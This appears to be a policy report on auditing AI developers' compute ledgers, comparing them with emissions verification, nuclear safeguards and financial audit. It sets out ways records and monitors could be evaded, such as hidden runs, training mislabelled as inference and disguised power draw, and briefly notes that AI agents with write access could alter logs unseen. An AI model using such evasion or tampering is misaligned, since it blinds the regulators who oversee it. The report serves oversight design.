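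Double-entry bookkeeping wouldn't add a second party to a compute ledger. The ledger could record every chip-hour twice, once as capacity and once as a use, but the developer would write both entries. The two sides would therefore still balance after the developer moved ten million chip-hours from inference to training.

Auditors can verify some things that have no counterparty, such as goods in a company's own warehouse, by counting them. They can't count past compute this way, because a chip-hour is gone once the chip has run. An auditor can watch a cluster at work, but under the PCAOB standard, observation is evidence only about the moment at which it takes place. Reperformance, another procedure in the standard, is more promising. The auditor independently repeats something the company did, which for training means re-running segments from saved checkpoints.

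Outside customers are counterparties for some of the developer's inference, so an auditor can use their bills to test the inference hours in the ledger without relying on the developer's word. If the ledger shows 86 million chip-hours of inference and the paid requests would have needed only 50 million, the developer has to account for the other 36 million. Some of those hours will have gone to free users, who receive no invoice, and some to the developer's own staff, but the rest might be a training run recorded as inference.

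## What emissions monitoring, reporting and verification teaches

No trading partner can confirm how much carbon dioxide a coal-fired power station released, just as none can confirm a training run that a developer carries out on its own chips. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) still makes thousands of plants account for their emissions every year through monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV). A plant must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emits, and allowances have a market price, so underreporting saves it money.

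### One yearly cycle

| When | What happens in the EU ETS | Possible equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before the year starts | An authority approves the plant's monitoring plan | A regulator approves the developer's method of counting FLOP |
| 1 January to 31 December | The plant monitors its emissions | The developer enters every job in its ledger |
| By 31 March of the next year | An accredited verifier checks the annual report and the plant submits it | An auditor checks the year's compute, which becomes the next baseline |
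| By 30 September | The plant surrenders its allowances | None |

The monitoring plan states which meters the plant will read, how it will sample its fuel and which formulas it will use. The European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation*, a guide for plant operators, compares the plan to a cook's recipe. A plant must get the authority's approval for any significant change to the plan, so it can't wait for the year's readings and then choose the formula that gives the lowest total. Approving a developer's counting method in advance would likewise stop the developer from switching methods between years to hide growth.

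Most plants calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn:

emissions = fuel quantity × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor

The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor corrects for carbon that doesn't burn. For example, 100,000 tonnes of coal at 25 gigajoules a tonne contain 2.5 million gigajoules. If all the carbon burns and the emission factor is 0.0946 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, the coal releases 236,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The hardware formula for compute has a similar structure. An outsider can check the number of chips or the tonnes of coal fairly easily, but has to rely on the operator's own measurements for utilisation and carbon content.

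The plant hires the verifier, but a national body accredits and supervises it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires the verifier to be independent of both the plant and the authority. The verifier follows the data from the original meter readings to the final report, compares them with outside sources, repeats calculations and visits the site. A reviewer who took no part in this work then examines the file.

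For airlines, the verifier also has to check that no flight is missing from the airline's report, using air traffic data from Eurocontrol or a similar organisation. This works well because the airline doesn't compile that data. No organisation records training runs the way air traffic control records flights, although cloud providers come close for rented chips.

Some plants transfer nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, to other plants, and both the sender and the receiver may measure the flow. When they do, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) requires the verifier to check whether measurement uncertainty can explain any difference between the two figures. Similarly, an AI developer and its cloud provider could both log chip-hours, and any gap too large for measurement uncertainty to explain would need another explanation.

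The last step has no counterpart in a growth limit. An EU plant has no fixed limit of its own, so if it emits more than it planned, it can buy more allowances before the September deadline. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, a plant that surrenders too few pays a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, which rises with inflation, and the authorities publish its name. A developer that exceeds its growth limit has already trained the model, so an auditor should settle the baseline before a large run begins, not three months after the year ends.

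### Tolerances, gaps and old records

A verifier gives "reasonable assurance" that a report contains no material misstatement. The European Commission defines this assurance as high but not absolute. A misstatement is normally material if it exceeds 5% of reported emissions, or 2% for plants and airlines that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. The June 2025 amendment left both thresholds unchanged.

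These percentages apply to omissions and errors, while the normal uncertainty of the instruments has its own limits. Plants in the strictest tier must determine their fuel quantity to within 1.5%, and those in the loosest to within 7.5%. Both limits are much tighter than the 30% margin the Commission allows for training compute.

Even the tolerances used for emissions would be loose for a growth rate. If this year's figure is 5% too low and last year's is 5% too high, true growth is 1.75 when reported growth is 1.58. With errors of 2%, true growth could still be 1.64. An emissions verifier may treat a misstatement below the tolerance as material because of its nature or circumstances, and a compute auditor would need the same discretion. Any misstatement that changes the verdict should count as material. In the earlier example of false dates, a developer got under its limit by moving less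 than 2% of the year's compute into the previous December.

Better Regulation's *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps for emissions reporting* requires a plant with missing emissions data to use "conservative surrogate data" and to have a written procedure for producing them. For gas concentrations that the plant measures in its chimney, the substitute is the average plus two standard deviations. If the plant submits no valid report, the authority makes its own conservative estimate.

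Whether an estimate is cautious depends on how it will be used. If a plant fills a gap in its emissions data without an approved method, the verifier checks that the estimate isn't too low. Some plants also receive free allowances based on their past production, which they report every five years in a baseline data report. They could get more allowances by overstating production, so the verifier checks that a substitute figure in this report is neither too low nor too high.

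A ratio rule could go further and fill gaps with high values for this year and low values for last year. Suppose a developer loses ten days of utilisation logs from each of two 90-day runs, one in each year, and utilisation on the remaining days averages 40% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The auditor could assume utilisation two standard deviations above the average for this year's missing days (44%) and two below it for last year's (36%). This would raise measured growth by about 2%. If the developer had lost all the logs and the auditor had to use the same two figures throughout, measured growth would rise by 22%. The penalty would therefore increase with the amount of missing data.

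Better Regulation's *Article 67 Records and documentation* requires plants to keep their records for at least 10 years, three years longer than auditors of US listed companies have to keep their working papers. Under Better Regulation's *Annex IX Minimum data and information to be retained*, the records include documents that justify each change of method. A compute auditor would need the same kind of documents to find out whether a developer changed its method to measure compute more accurately or to make its figures look better.

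Smaller emitters get simpler rules. In a newer emissions trading system for fuel suppliers, those with emissions below 1,000 tonnes a year can calculate the fuel they sold from purchase records and estimated changes in stock, according to EUR-Lex (2025). A regulator could similarly let developers far below the compute floor report from their cloud invoices.

### When the counting method changes

The EU ETS needs only limited rules for comparing years, because a plant surrenders allowances for one year at a time. National emissions inventories need more, because many countries have promised cuts relative to an earlier year, often 1990. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, sets the methods in its *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*. A country that adopts a new method should also use it to recalculate all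 the earlier years.

Sometimes the old data aren't detailed enough for the new method. The guidelines then allow several substitutes, including one called overlap. The country applies both methods to the same recent years and uses the average ratio between them to convert the older figures:

converted old figure = old figure × average of (new method ÷ old method)

Suppose a developer estimated its largest run of 2026 at 1.00 × 10^26 FLOP by assuming a standard utilisation. In 2027 the regulator requires developers to measure utilisation from the chips' activity logs, and the largest run comes to 1.50 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute appears to have grown by a factor of 1.50, within the limit of 1.58. The 2026 run can't be recalculated by the new method because nobody kept its activity logs, so the auditor calculates three 2027 runs by both methods. The new method gives 86%, 90% and 94% of the old result,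 an average of 90%. The auditor therefore reduces the 2026 figure to 0.90 × 10^26 FLOP, which raises the growth factor to 1.67, above the limit.

The developer might object that three runs are a small sample, but even with the most favourable ratio, 94%, growth would be just under 1.60 and the verdict would not change. If the run had been slightly smaller, the verdict might have changed, and the auditor would have had to look for better evidence. Overlap also works only if the ratio was about the same in 2026. If the developer's software had become much more efficient since then, the assumed utilisation would have been wrong by a different amount. Recalculating fully from the original inputs is better whenever they survive.

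### When developers merge or split

Companies buy and sell parts of themselves, which countries rarely do, and this makes a company's emissions harder to compare from year to year. Most companies that report emissions follow the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2004), from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. A company picks a base year and measures later emissions against it. If it buys another company and the effect is significant, it adds that company's emissions to its own base year. If it sells a division, it subtracts the division's emissions. It does not adjust the base year for ordinary growth or decline.

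The same rule would suit a limit on total yearly compute. Suppose a developer that used 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 buys another that used 0.4 × 10^27, and both businesses use the same amounts in 2027. The combined total of 1.4 × 10^27 would be 40% above the buyer's old baseline, although neither business has grown. Adding the acquired developer's 2026 compute to the baseline reduces measured growth to zero and sets the cap at 2.21 × 10^27, the sum of the two earlier caps.

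When one developer buys another, adding their baselines would be a mistake under a limit on the largest run. If the buyer's largest run took 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the other developer's took 0.4 × 10^26, the sum would allow a run of 2.21 × 10^26, although neither company has done a run above 1.0 × 10^26. The combined company should use the larger baseline, which gives a cap of 1.58 × 10^26.

Two details of the standard would close loopholes:

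- If the company being bought didn't exist in the base year, the buyer adds nothing for that year. A developer couldn't raise its 2026 baseline by buying a company founded in 2027.
- Several small purchases can require an adjustment together even if none is significant alone.

The standard lets each company choose its own threshold for a significant change. A compute regulator should set one threshold for everyone and subtract from the seller's baseline whatever it adds to the buyer's.

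### Falsified coal tests in China

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 with 2,162 power companies, which together emitted about 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Each plant's reported emissions depended on laboratory tests of its coal. A plant without valid tests had to assume a carbon content of 0.03356 tonnes per gigajoule, about 30% above the IPCC's standard figure of 0.0258 for bituminous coal. A plant that had skipped the tests but burned coal matching the IPCC figure could cut its reported emissions by 23% by forging results.

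In March 2022 China's environment ministry publicly named four firms for problems that included altered test reports, fake coal samples and careless verification. The firms were consultants, verifiers and a laboratory that served power companies. Outside certificates had therefore added little protection, because some of the people issuing or checking them had helped cause these problems.

The penalties were also small compared with the possible gain. For a plant reporting a million tonnes of emissions, lowering that figure by 23% was worth up to 11.5 million yuan at an allowance price of about 50 yuan per tonne. The maximum fine for a false report was 30,000 yuan, although authorities could also deduct the unreported tonnes from the plant's next allocation.

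The cautious default for missing data had unintentionally increased the reward for forgery. In 2022 the ministry lowered the default by 8%, to 0.03085. That reduced the gain from forged tests in this example from 23% to 16%, but it also made honest testing less worthwhile. A compute regulator would face the same trade-off when deciding how severely to treat missing utilisation logs. A harsh default is safe only if auditors can tell real logs from invented ones, for example by checking them against fingerprints the developer deposited during the run.

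### CFC-11 in the atmosphere

The CFC-11 case shows how outsiders can disprove a declaration without access to the records behind it. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once widely used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end almost all production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

The gas stays in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average, so scientists can work out global emissions from the amount in the air:

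emissions = yearly change in the amount + amount ÷ average lifetime

If emissions of CFC-11 fall, the amount in the air should decline at a predictable rate. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. It calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, to about 25% above the average for 2002 to 2012. Leaks from old foam and equipment could not easily explain a lasting rise, so the most likely explanation was unreported new production.

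*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The study combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The stations were too far from many other regions to identify where the rest of the global rise came from.

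The estimate for eastern China had an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes, more than 40% of the figure, but it was still damaging evidence because the declared production was practically zero. Auditors of a growth limit will rarely have such an easy comparison. If a developer claims 1.58 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that took 1.2 × 10^26, an estimate with a 40% margin is too imprecise to distinguish the two figures.

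Public exposure of the rise in CFC-11 emissions seems to have helped reverse it. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes lower than the average for 2014–2018. But the rise was discovered several years after it began, a long delay for a limit that applies annually.

### North Korea's declared plutonium

In its first declaration of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon, and laboratory tests of the samples pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

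Plutonium contains a natural clock. One of its forms, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time since separation is approximately

t = 20.6 × ln(1 + R) years

Ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16 would correspond to about one, two and three years. A single operation should leave particles of one age, so a mixture of ages contradicts the declaration. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said came from the same operation.

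The samples proved that the declaration was wrong, but the missing plutonium could have amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The fuel rods still in the reactor held more evidence, because each rod's composition depends on where it was and how long it was there. In 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors select and set aside the ones they needed. The IAEA concluded that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history from them. An auditor might similarly find that a developer made a false statement about an old run and still have no figure for the baseline. The rule would then need a default baseline, as it would if a developer had lost its logs.

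### Which traces past compute leaves

Computation releases heat that disperses within hours. Outsiders who audit a computation years later have to rely on what it required, such as chips and electricity, and on any weights that survive.

Sellers' records can give a nearly exact count of the chips a developer owned, but the count is a poor guide to how heavily the chips were used. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilisation or 4.6 × 10^26 at 60%, so purchase records alone couldn't disprove a claim three times the true figure. They would be more useful for checking a small developer that had used its whole cluster for one run, because its true figure would be closer to the most its chips could perform, leaving less room to overstate it.

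**Electricity.** The meter at a large site is typically accurate to within about 1%, but converting energy into FLOP adds several errors. Suppose the auditor knows the power for cooling and other overheads to within 5%, the average draw of each chip to within 10%, and utilisation to within 25%. If the errors are independent, the combined margin is

√(1² + 5² + 10² + 25²) ≈ 27%

If each year's estimate had a separate error of this size, growth between the two years would be uncertain by nearly 40%. Much of the error would cancel if the developer used the same chips and similar software in both years. The calculation also assumes that the site did nothing except train one model. If a site is used for both training and inference, the bill gives only an upper limit for either.

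A data centre that burns gas to make its own electricity also has fuel invoices. In the EU, plants with more than 20 megawatts of fuel-burning capacity generally fall under the ETS, so such a site may already have a verified emissions report for each year. An auditor could use that report to check the electricity figure, but not to find out what the chips computed.

**The model's weights.** A trained model is the closest thing to a plutonium sample, because it is a product of the activity itself. More training usually lowers its prediction error, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured the relationship in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, they found

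prediction error ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

An auditor who knows the number of parameters, N, and measures the model's error could in principle solve for the number of training tokens, D. Suppose a developer says it trained a 500-billion-parameter model on 50 trillion tokens. The formula predicts an error of about 1.793. If the developer had really used 31.6 trillion tokens, the error would be about 1.801. The claim would be 58% too high, which is a whole year's permitted growth, but the measured error would differ by less than 0.5%.

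The formula comes from much smaller models, and cleaner data or a better design could easily cause a difference of that size. The benefit of a training token depends on the text and the method, whereas americium builds up at the same rate in every laboratory. The weights can therefore help show that training took place, but they are a poor measure of the amount of training.

An upper limit is still the right kind of evidence for checking a baseline, because the developer has an incentive to overstate it. Electricity records would give a tighter limit if they showed when the site used its power. Users' requests tend to rise and fall over the day, while a long training run draws fairly steady power, so hourly readings may help separate the two where a monthly bill can't. A regulator would have to require electricity suppliers to keep those readings for as long as developers keep their ledgers.

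## How the records could be falsified and what would reveal it

A developer can falsify its compute records in at least seven ways. Some involve hiding this year's work and others involve exaggerating last year's, so evidence that exposes one may not expose another.

| Falsification | Rules it defeats | Does it defeat a fixed threshold? | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a run | Every limit on compute, and minimum shares | Yes | Unexplained chip-hours, electricity use, chip registries, staff |
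| Entering training as inference or safety work | Limits on single runs or on growth in the largest run, and minimum shares | Yes for inference; for safety work, only if the rule exempts it | Replay of sampled outputs, customers' bills, weight comparisons |
| Overstating past compute | Ratio rules | No | Fingerprints from the time, re-run segments, old purchase and electricity records |
| Concealing a parent or teacher | Limits that count inherited compute | Only if it counts inherited compute | Weight comparisons for a parent; chip-hours and query logs for a teacher |
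| Changing dates | Ratio rules, published schedules, minimum ages | No, unless the rule exempts older models | Dates of deposits, cloud invoices, hourly power readings |
| Dividing a run among companies | Any limit that applies to each company separately | Yes | Ownership records, payments, traffic between sites, weight comparisons |
| Destroying records | Ratio rules, and limits that count inherited compute | Sometimes, if the records are recent | Outside copies, and deposited fingerprints that match no surviving file |

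A false label doesn't always help the developer. A limit on total yearly compute also counts inference and safety research, so recording a training run as inference doesn't lower the developer's total.

Backdating helps a developer under a ratio rule or a minimum-age rule, but postdating helps under a published schedule, because the next year's ceiling is higher. A run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP that ended in December 2026 would exceed the 0.2 OOMs target's ceiling of 6.31 × 10^24. If the developer recorded the end date as January 2027, when the ceiling is 10^25, the run would appear to comply. A fingerprint of the final checkpoint would expose the false date if a regulator had received it in December.

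A ratio rule needs a floor for newcomers, and a developer could stay under it by dividing a training run among several companies. Suppose the floor is 10^25 FLOP and eight affiliated companies train one model in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 FLOP before passing on the checkpoint. The final model has taken 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but no company has exceeded the floor. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring random starting weights that a verifier can reproduce, which would expose the second company in the chain because it starts from a trained checkpoint. The rule should also add together the compute of companies with the same owner. An auditor could test for undisclosed links by comparing the companies' weights.

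If a developer destroys its records, the deposited fingerprints can prove that the missing files existed, but auditors can't recover a baseline for measuring growth from them. Old logs matter much less under a fixed threshold, but without recent logs nobody can show that the developer declared every run.

### How many entries to check

A ledger may contain thousands of jobs, so an auditor will usually check a random sample. If a fraction f of the entries are false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one false entry is

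1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the entries are false, an auditor who checks 300 entries has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, provided the auditor recognises every false entry checked. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs to check about 600.

A developer can break a growth limit with a single false entry. In a ledger of 10,000 entries, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that entry, and the auditor would have to check 9,500 entries for a 95% chance. The developer could lower the chance of detection further by entering thousands of genuine small experiments separately.

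Financial auditors face the same problem when a few transactions account for most of the money. In monetary-unit sampling, they draw individual dollars at random and check the transaction each dollar belongs to, so a transaction of $1 million is a thousand times as likely to come up as one of $1,000. A compute auditor can draw FLOP in the same way. If the false entry accounts for 10% of the compute in the ledger, 29 draws have a 95% chance of including it, and padding the ledger with tiny jobs hardly changes that chance.

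Drawing entries with probability proportional to their recorded FLOP works well for auditing the baseline year, because exaggerating an entry makes it more likely to be drawn. It works badly for the current year, when the developer wants its figures to be low, because understating an entry makes it less likely to be drawn. Suppose the ledger shows about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and the developer has recorded a run of 3 × 10^25 as 3 × 10^23. That entry makes up about 0.1% of the recorded compute, so 29 draws have about a 3% chance of finding it.

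For the current year, the auditor should instead sample random chip-hours from a list of chips that the developer can't edit, and ask what each chip was doing in that hour. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s over 90 days, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would take up about 3.3% of the chip-hours. A sample of 91 would have a 95% probability of including at least one of the run's chip-hours. In a cluster ten times as large, the auditor would need about ten times as many samples for the same chance of finding that run.

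Sampling chips rather than entries gives the auditor a chance of finding a run that the developer never entered, as long as the chips that did the work are on the list. The auditor also needs evidence of what each sampled chip did, since the developer could misreport it.

### Finding chips that aren't on the list

A chip registry could supply the list. Owners would register their AI chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and update the entry with every sale. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as highly feasible, meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and think it would take less than a year to set up. They made their estimates in 2024, assuming political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have low confidence in most of them.

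New chips are easier to track than older ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of these chips. Millions of older chips left the factory before anyone kept a central record. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would try to find them by combining mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence work and inspections of suspicious sites. Ordinary serial numbers would not be enough to identify chips, because a determined owner could fake the numbers.

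An auditor checking a growth limit also needs old versions of the registry. If the regulator overwrites an entry when a chip moves or changes owners, nobody can use the registry later to check how many chips a developer had in its baseline year.

Scher and Thiergart think investigators could look for a hidden cluster by tracing spending on chips, other data centre components and raw materials. They rate this kind of financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues count financial audits only as a supplement to other checks, because a company can forge documents, as Wirecard's auditors discovered. They add that forgery is harder when employees can report it safely.

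Electricity use can reveal a large site but may not reveal a medium-sized one. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator. By the same ratio, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,700 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the EU's threshold. A 2023 estimate found about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and satellite images are unlikely to show which of them contain AI chips. A regulator can also compare a declared site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need, but this is difficult if the site mixes old and new chips or does other kinds of computing.

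The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can avoid checks that depend on tracing chips or their locations by renting data centre capacity in another country. A national registry wouldn't cover the rented chips unless the other country shared its records.

### Telling training from inference

Training that a developer records as inference is harder to expose than a run left out of the ledger, because its chips, hours and electricity are all recorded and only the label is false.

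The two kinds of work often look different from outside. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, thousands of chips started and stopped together, and the data centre's power use jumped or fell by tens of megawatts at once. Scher and Thiergart think a developer could smooth out such swings with only a small loss of performance, and could also disguise how busy the chips were, perhaps at a 20% higher cost. In an informal test in 2026, an AI system wrote training code that made a chip's power use trace the rough outline of a reclining man while the model being trained continued to learn.

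Power readings are therefore better evidence of how hard the chips worked than of what they computed. They are still useful for finding a hidden job running alongside a declared one. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that runs more slowly than the chips should allow or uses more electricity than it needs.

To find out what the chips worked on, a verifier could monitor the network and replay a sample of the work:

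1. Devices attached to the network record what enters and leaves each group of chips, and deposit fingerprints of the traffic.
2. The verifier picks some of the outputs at random.
3. For each one, the developer supplies the input, the program and the model weights that it says produced the output.
4. A separate server repeats the calculation and compares the result with the recorded output.

Genuine inference should pass this test, but a training step labelled as inference should fail because it can't be reproduced from just fixed weights and a short input.

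If the replay server has 1% of the data centre's compute, and repeating a calculation takes ten times as much compute as doing it the first time, the verifier can check one calculation in a thousand. A developer could then expect to record about a thousand false calculations before a check caught one. That might be harmless if each calculation is a short answer to a question, but not if each is a day of training, so the rule also has to limit the size of each calculation.

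A speed limit on the connections between groups of chips would also slow hidden training. At 10 megabytes a second, one full set of 8-bit weight adjustments for a trillion-parameter model takes more than a day to send. But developers are learning to send less. Covenant-72B was trained on about 20 separate groups of chips, which compressed the adjustments 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. If that worked equally well for a trillion-parameter model, which nobody has shown, the speed limit would slow training roughly tenfold.

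The monitoring equipment still has to be built. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose network hardware that fingerprints all the traffic, and a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, to run the checks. They think verification hardware outside the AI chips might take only several months of focused work to design and install, but leave open how difficult and expensive the network scheme would be at scale. Baker and colleagues note that monitoring all the traffic between individual chips would mean redesigning proprietary equipment right next to the chips. Devices further away are easier to install but miss part of the traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre both sides trust is one to six years away, and that the ability to re-run parts of declared work is one to five years away. They rate both as moderately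 feasible, meaning fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year.

Chips could also sign records of their own work. Baker and colleagues think this would eventually give the most precise evidence, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind, counting both its own and AMD's. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so adding equipment to existing data centres seems better for the next few years.

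Replay can't separate safety work from other training, because the calculations may be the same. An auditor can instead track how the resulting checkpoint is used. If a commercial model's weights descend from a checkpoint made during "safety research", the compute used to make that checkpoint should count toward the commercial model.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can often detect what instruments miss. They can count chips, compare them with the registry and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. They can also visit a data centre during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Some false records can be recognised simply because they are implausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

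Large training projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini credits 1,254, and neither list is likely to include everyone who builds or maintains the data centres. If each of k people who know about a violation has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of 287 people had only a 1% chance of reporting the falsification, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If the developer needed just ten people, the chance would be less than 10%, and probably lower still, because the developer would choose them for their loyalty.

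Inflating a baseline might take only one or two people with access to the ledger, but everyone who worked on the earlier run knows roughly how many chips it used and how long it took. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence. If the engineers saw last year's declared figure, many of them would notice that it was 58% too high. The scheme should include former employees, since some people who worked on the baseline run may have left. Baker and colleagues also propose regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Verifiers could interview employees separately and look for contradictions.

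These methods need little new technology, so a regulator could introduce them quickly. Their reliability is uncertain, and it may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people see how the developer trains a model. AI agents with write access to the logs could also alter entries without any employee knowing.

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. Three are technical (security features in the chips, network monitoring and physical sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies). In principle, each layer could detect a violation by itself. If two layers each caught 70% of violations independently, together they would catch 91%. The combined rate would be lower if one person could defeat both, for example a site manager who controls the sensors and decides which employees the verifiers meet.

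To catch a violation split between declared and secret clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest searching in each place for violations half the size of the one that matters. This is difficult under a growth limit, where the auditor may already be looking for an excess of only 10% and would then have to detect one of 5%.

### Can nearly all large compute be watched?

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* includes Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would let each country verify what the other's AI companies are doing. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the case that it is feasible. About 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping each new data centre might add 0.1% to 1% to its cost. A secret project built from smuggled chips would fall behind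 the declared projects.

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They conclude this even assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that developers could evade the technical layers until much more research and testing is done.

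Critics of Plan A doubt that verifiers could account for the remaining chips, recognise disguised training or protect companies' secrets. Even 1% of the world's compute could be a lot. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, 1% would be 100,000 of them, enough for 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The AI Futures Project thinks the unmonitored share could be as low as 0.1%, the optimistic end of its range.

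Supporters can reply that 100,000 chips give a country little advantage when the declared projects have millions. This is a good answer if the purpose is to stop one country from secretly overtaking another, but a weaker one for a growth limit, because a developer far behind the frontier can still train a model many times larger than its previous one. The unmonitored chips would be a much smaller problem if a thousand owners had 100 each than if one owner had them all.

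Disguised training is a problem even in known data centres. Rice's theorem implies that no automatic test can correctly decide for every possible program whether it trains a model. Plan A avoids this problem by allowing only approved inference programs and approved weights, so the verifier only has to confirm that a calculation used them. But developers change their software often, and somebody would have to approve each change. An approved program can also produce text that the developer later uses as training data, and replay would correctly classify that work as inference.

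The need for secrecy makes the records harder to check, because a replay server controlled by the verifier would handle users' private questions and the developer's unpublished methods. Plan A would make much AI research public, which weakens this objection for anyone who accepts that part of the plan. Intelligence agencies and armed forces probably wouldn't agree to make their own research public. If a rule exempted them, a company could try to record ordinary training as a secret government project.

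Even with good instruments, someone has to judge whether an unexplained 2% of chip-hours is a bookkeeping error or part of a hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for an explanation, then escalate to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt at the cluster and partial penalties. A developer might exploit this by producing so many harmless discrepancies that investigators stop taking them seriously.

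The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for verification hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The pessimists are mostly considering rival states that could spend billions on evasion, make their own chips and silence witnesses. A company under a national growth limit has fewer options. Its government can search its offices, demand its suppliers' records and prosecute its managers, so detecting a large hidden run seems much more feasible than verifying a treaty between rivals. Small excesses would be hard to detect in both cases.

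Even the optimists' equipment won't help establish a baseline for a period before it was installed. If a regulator wants 2028 to be a reliable baseline year, it has to open the chip registry and start collecting fingerprints before the year begins.

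## Who would keep and check the records, and what current law requires

A developer, its cloud provider, a national regulator or an international body could keep a compute ledger from year to year. The developer knows the most but has the most to gain from a false entry. The others have less reason to lie but depend more on information from others.

| Keeper | What it can see | Whom it has to trust |
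|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own jobs, code, data, checkpoints and parent models | Its staff, its AI agents and the makers of any outside parent model |
| Cloud provider | Chips rented, hours, power use and network traffic, but normally no code or data | The customer, for what it trained, and other providers if the customer uses several |
| National regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand from companies in its country | Developers and providers, unless its own inspectors test their figures |
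| International body | What member states report or let its inspectors see | National regulators |

### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim and colleagues compare the data that cloud providers hold by how easily a customer could distort them. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing records, which show how many chips they rented and for how long. They could disguise their power use, network traffic and chip activity by changing how a job runs, though this would probably reduce performance.

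Billing records put an upper limit on the compute used in any single run, because a customer can't have used more than its rented chips could provide. This limit is useful for checking a baseline. But providers keep usage data only for as long as the law or their own business requires, so a growth rule would have to set a minimum retention period.

Software can often identify what kind of job a customer is running. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, programs trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software than real customers use. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm could lead a provider to report an innocent customer.

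A customer can also train part of a model with one provider and then move the checkpoint to another. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total amount of compute used, so that they can spot a cluster large enough for a reportable run even if the customer leaves early.

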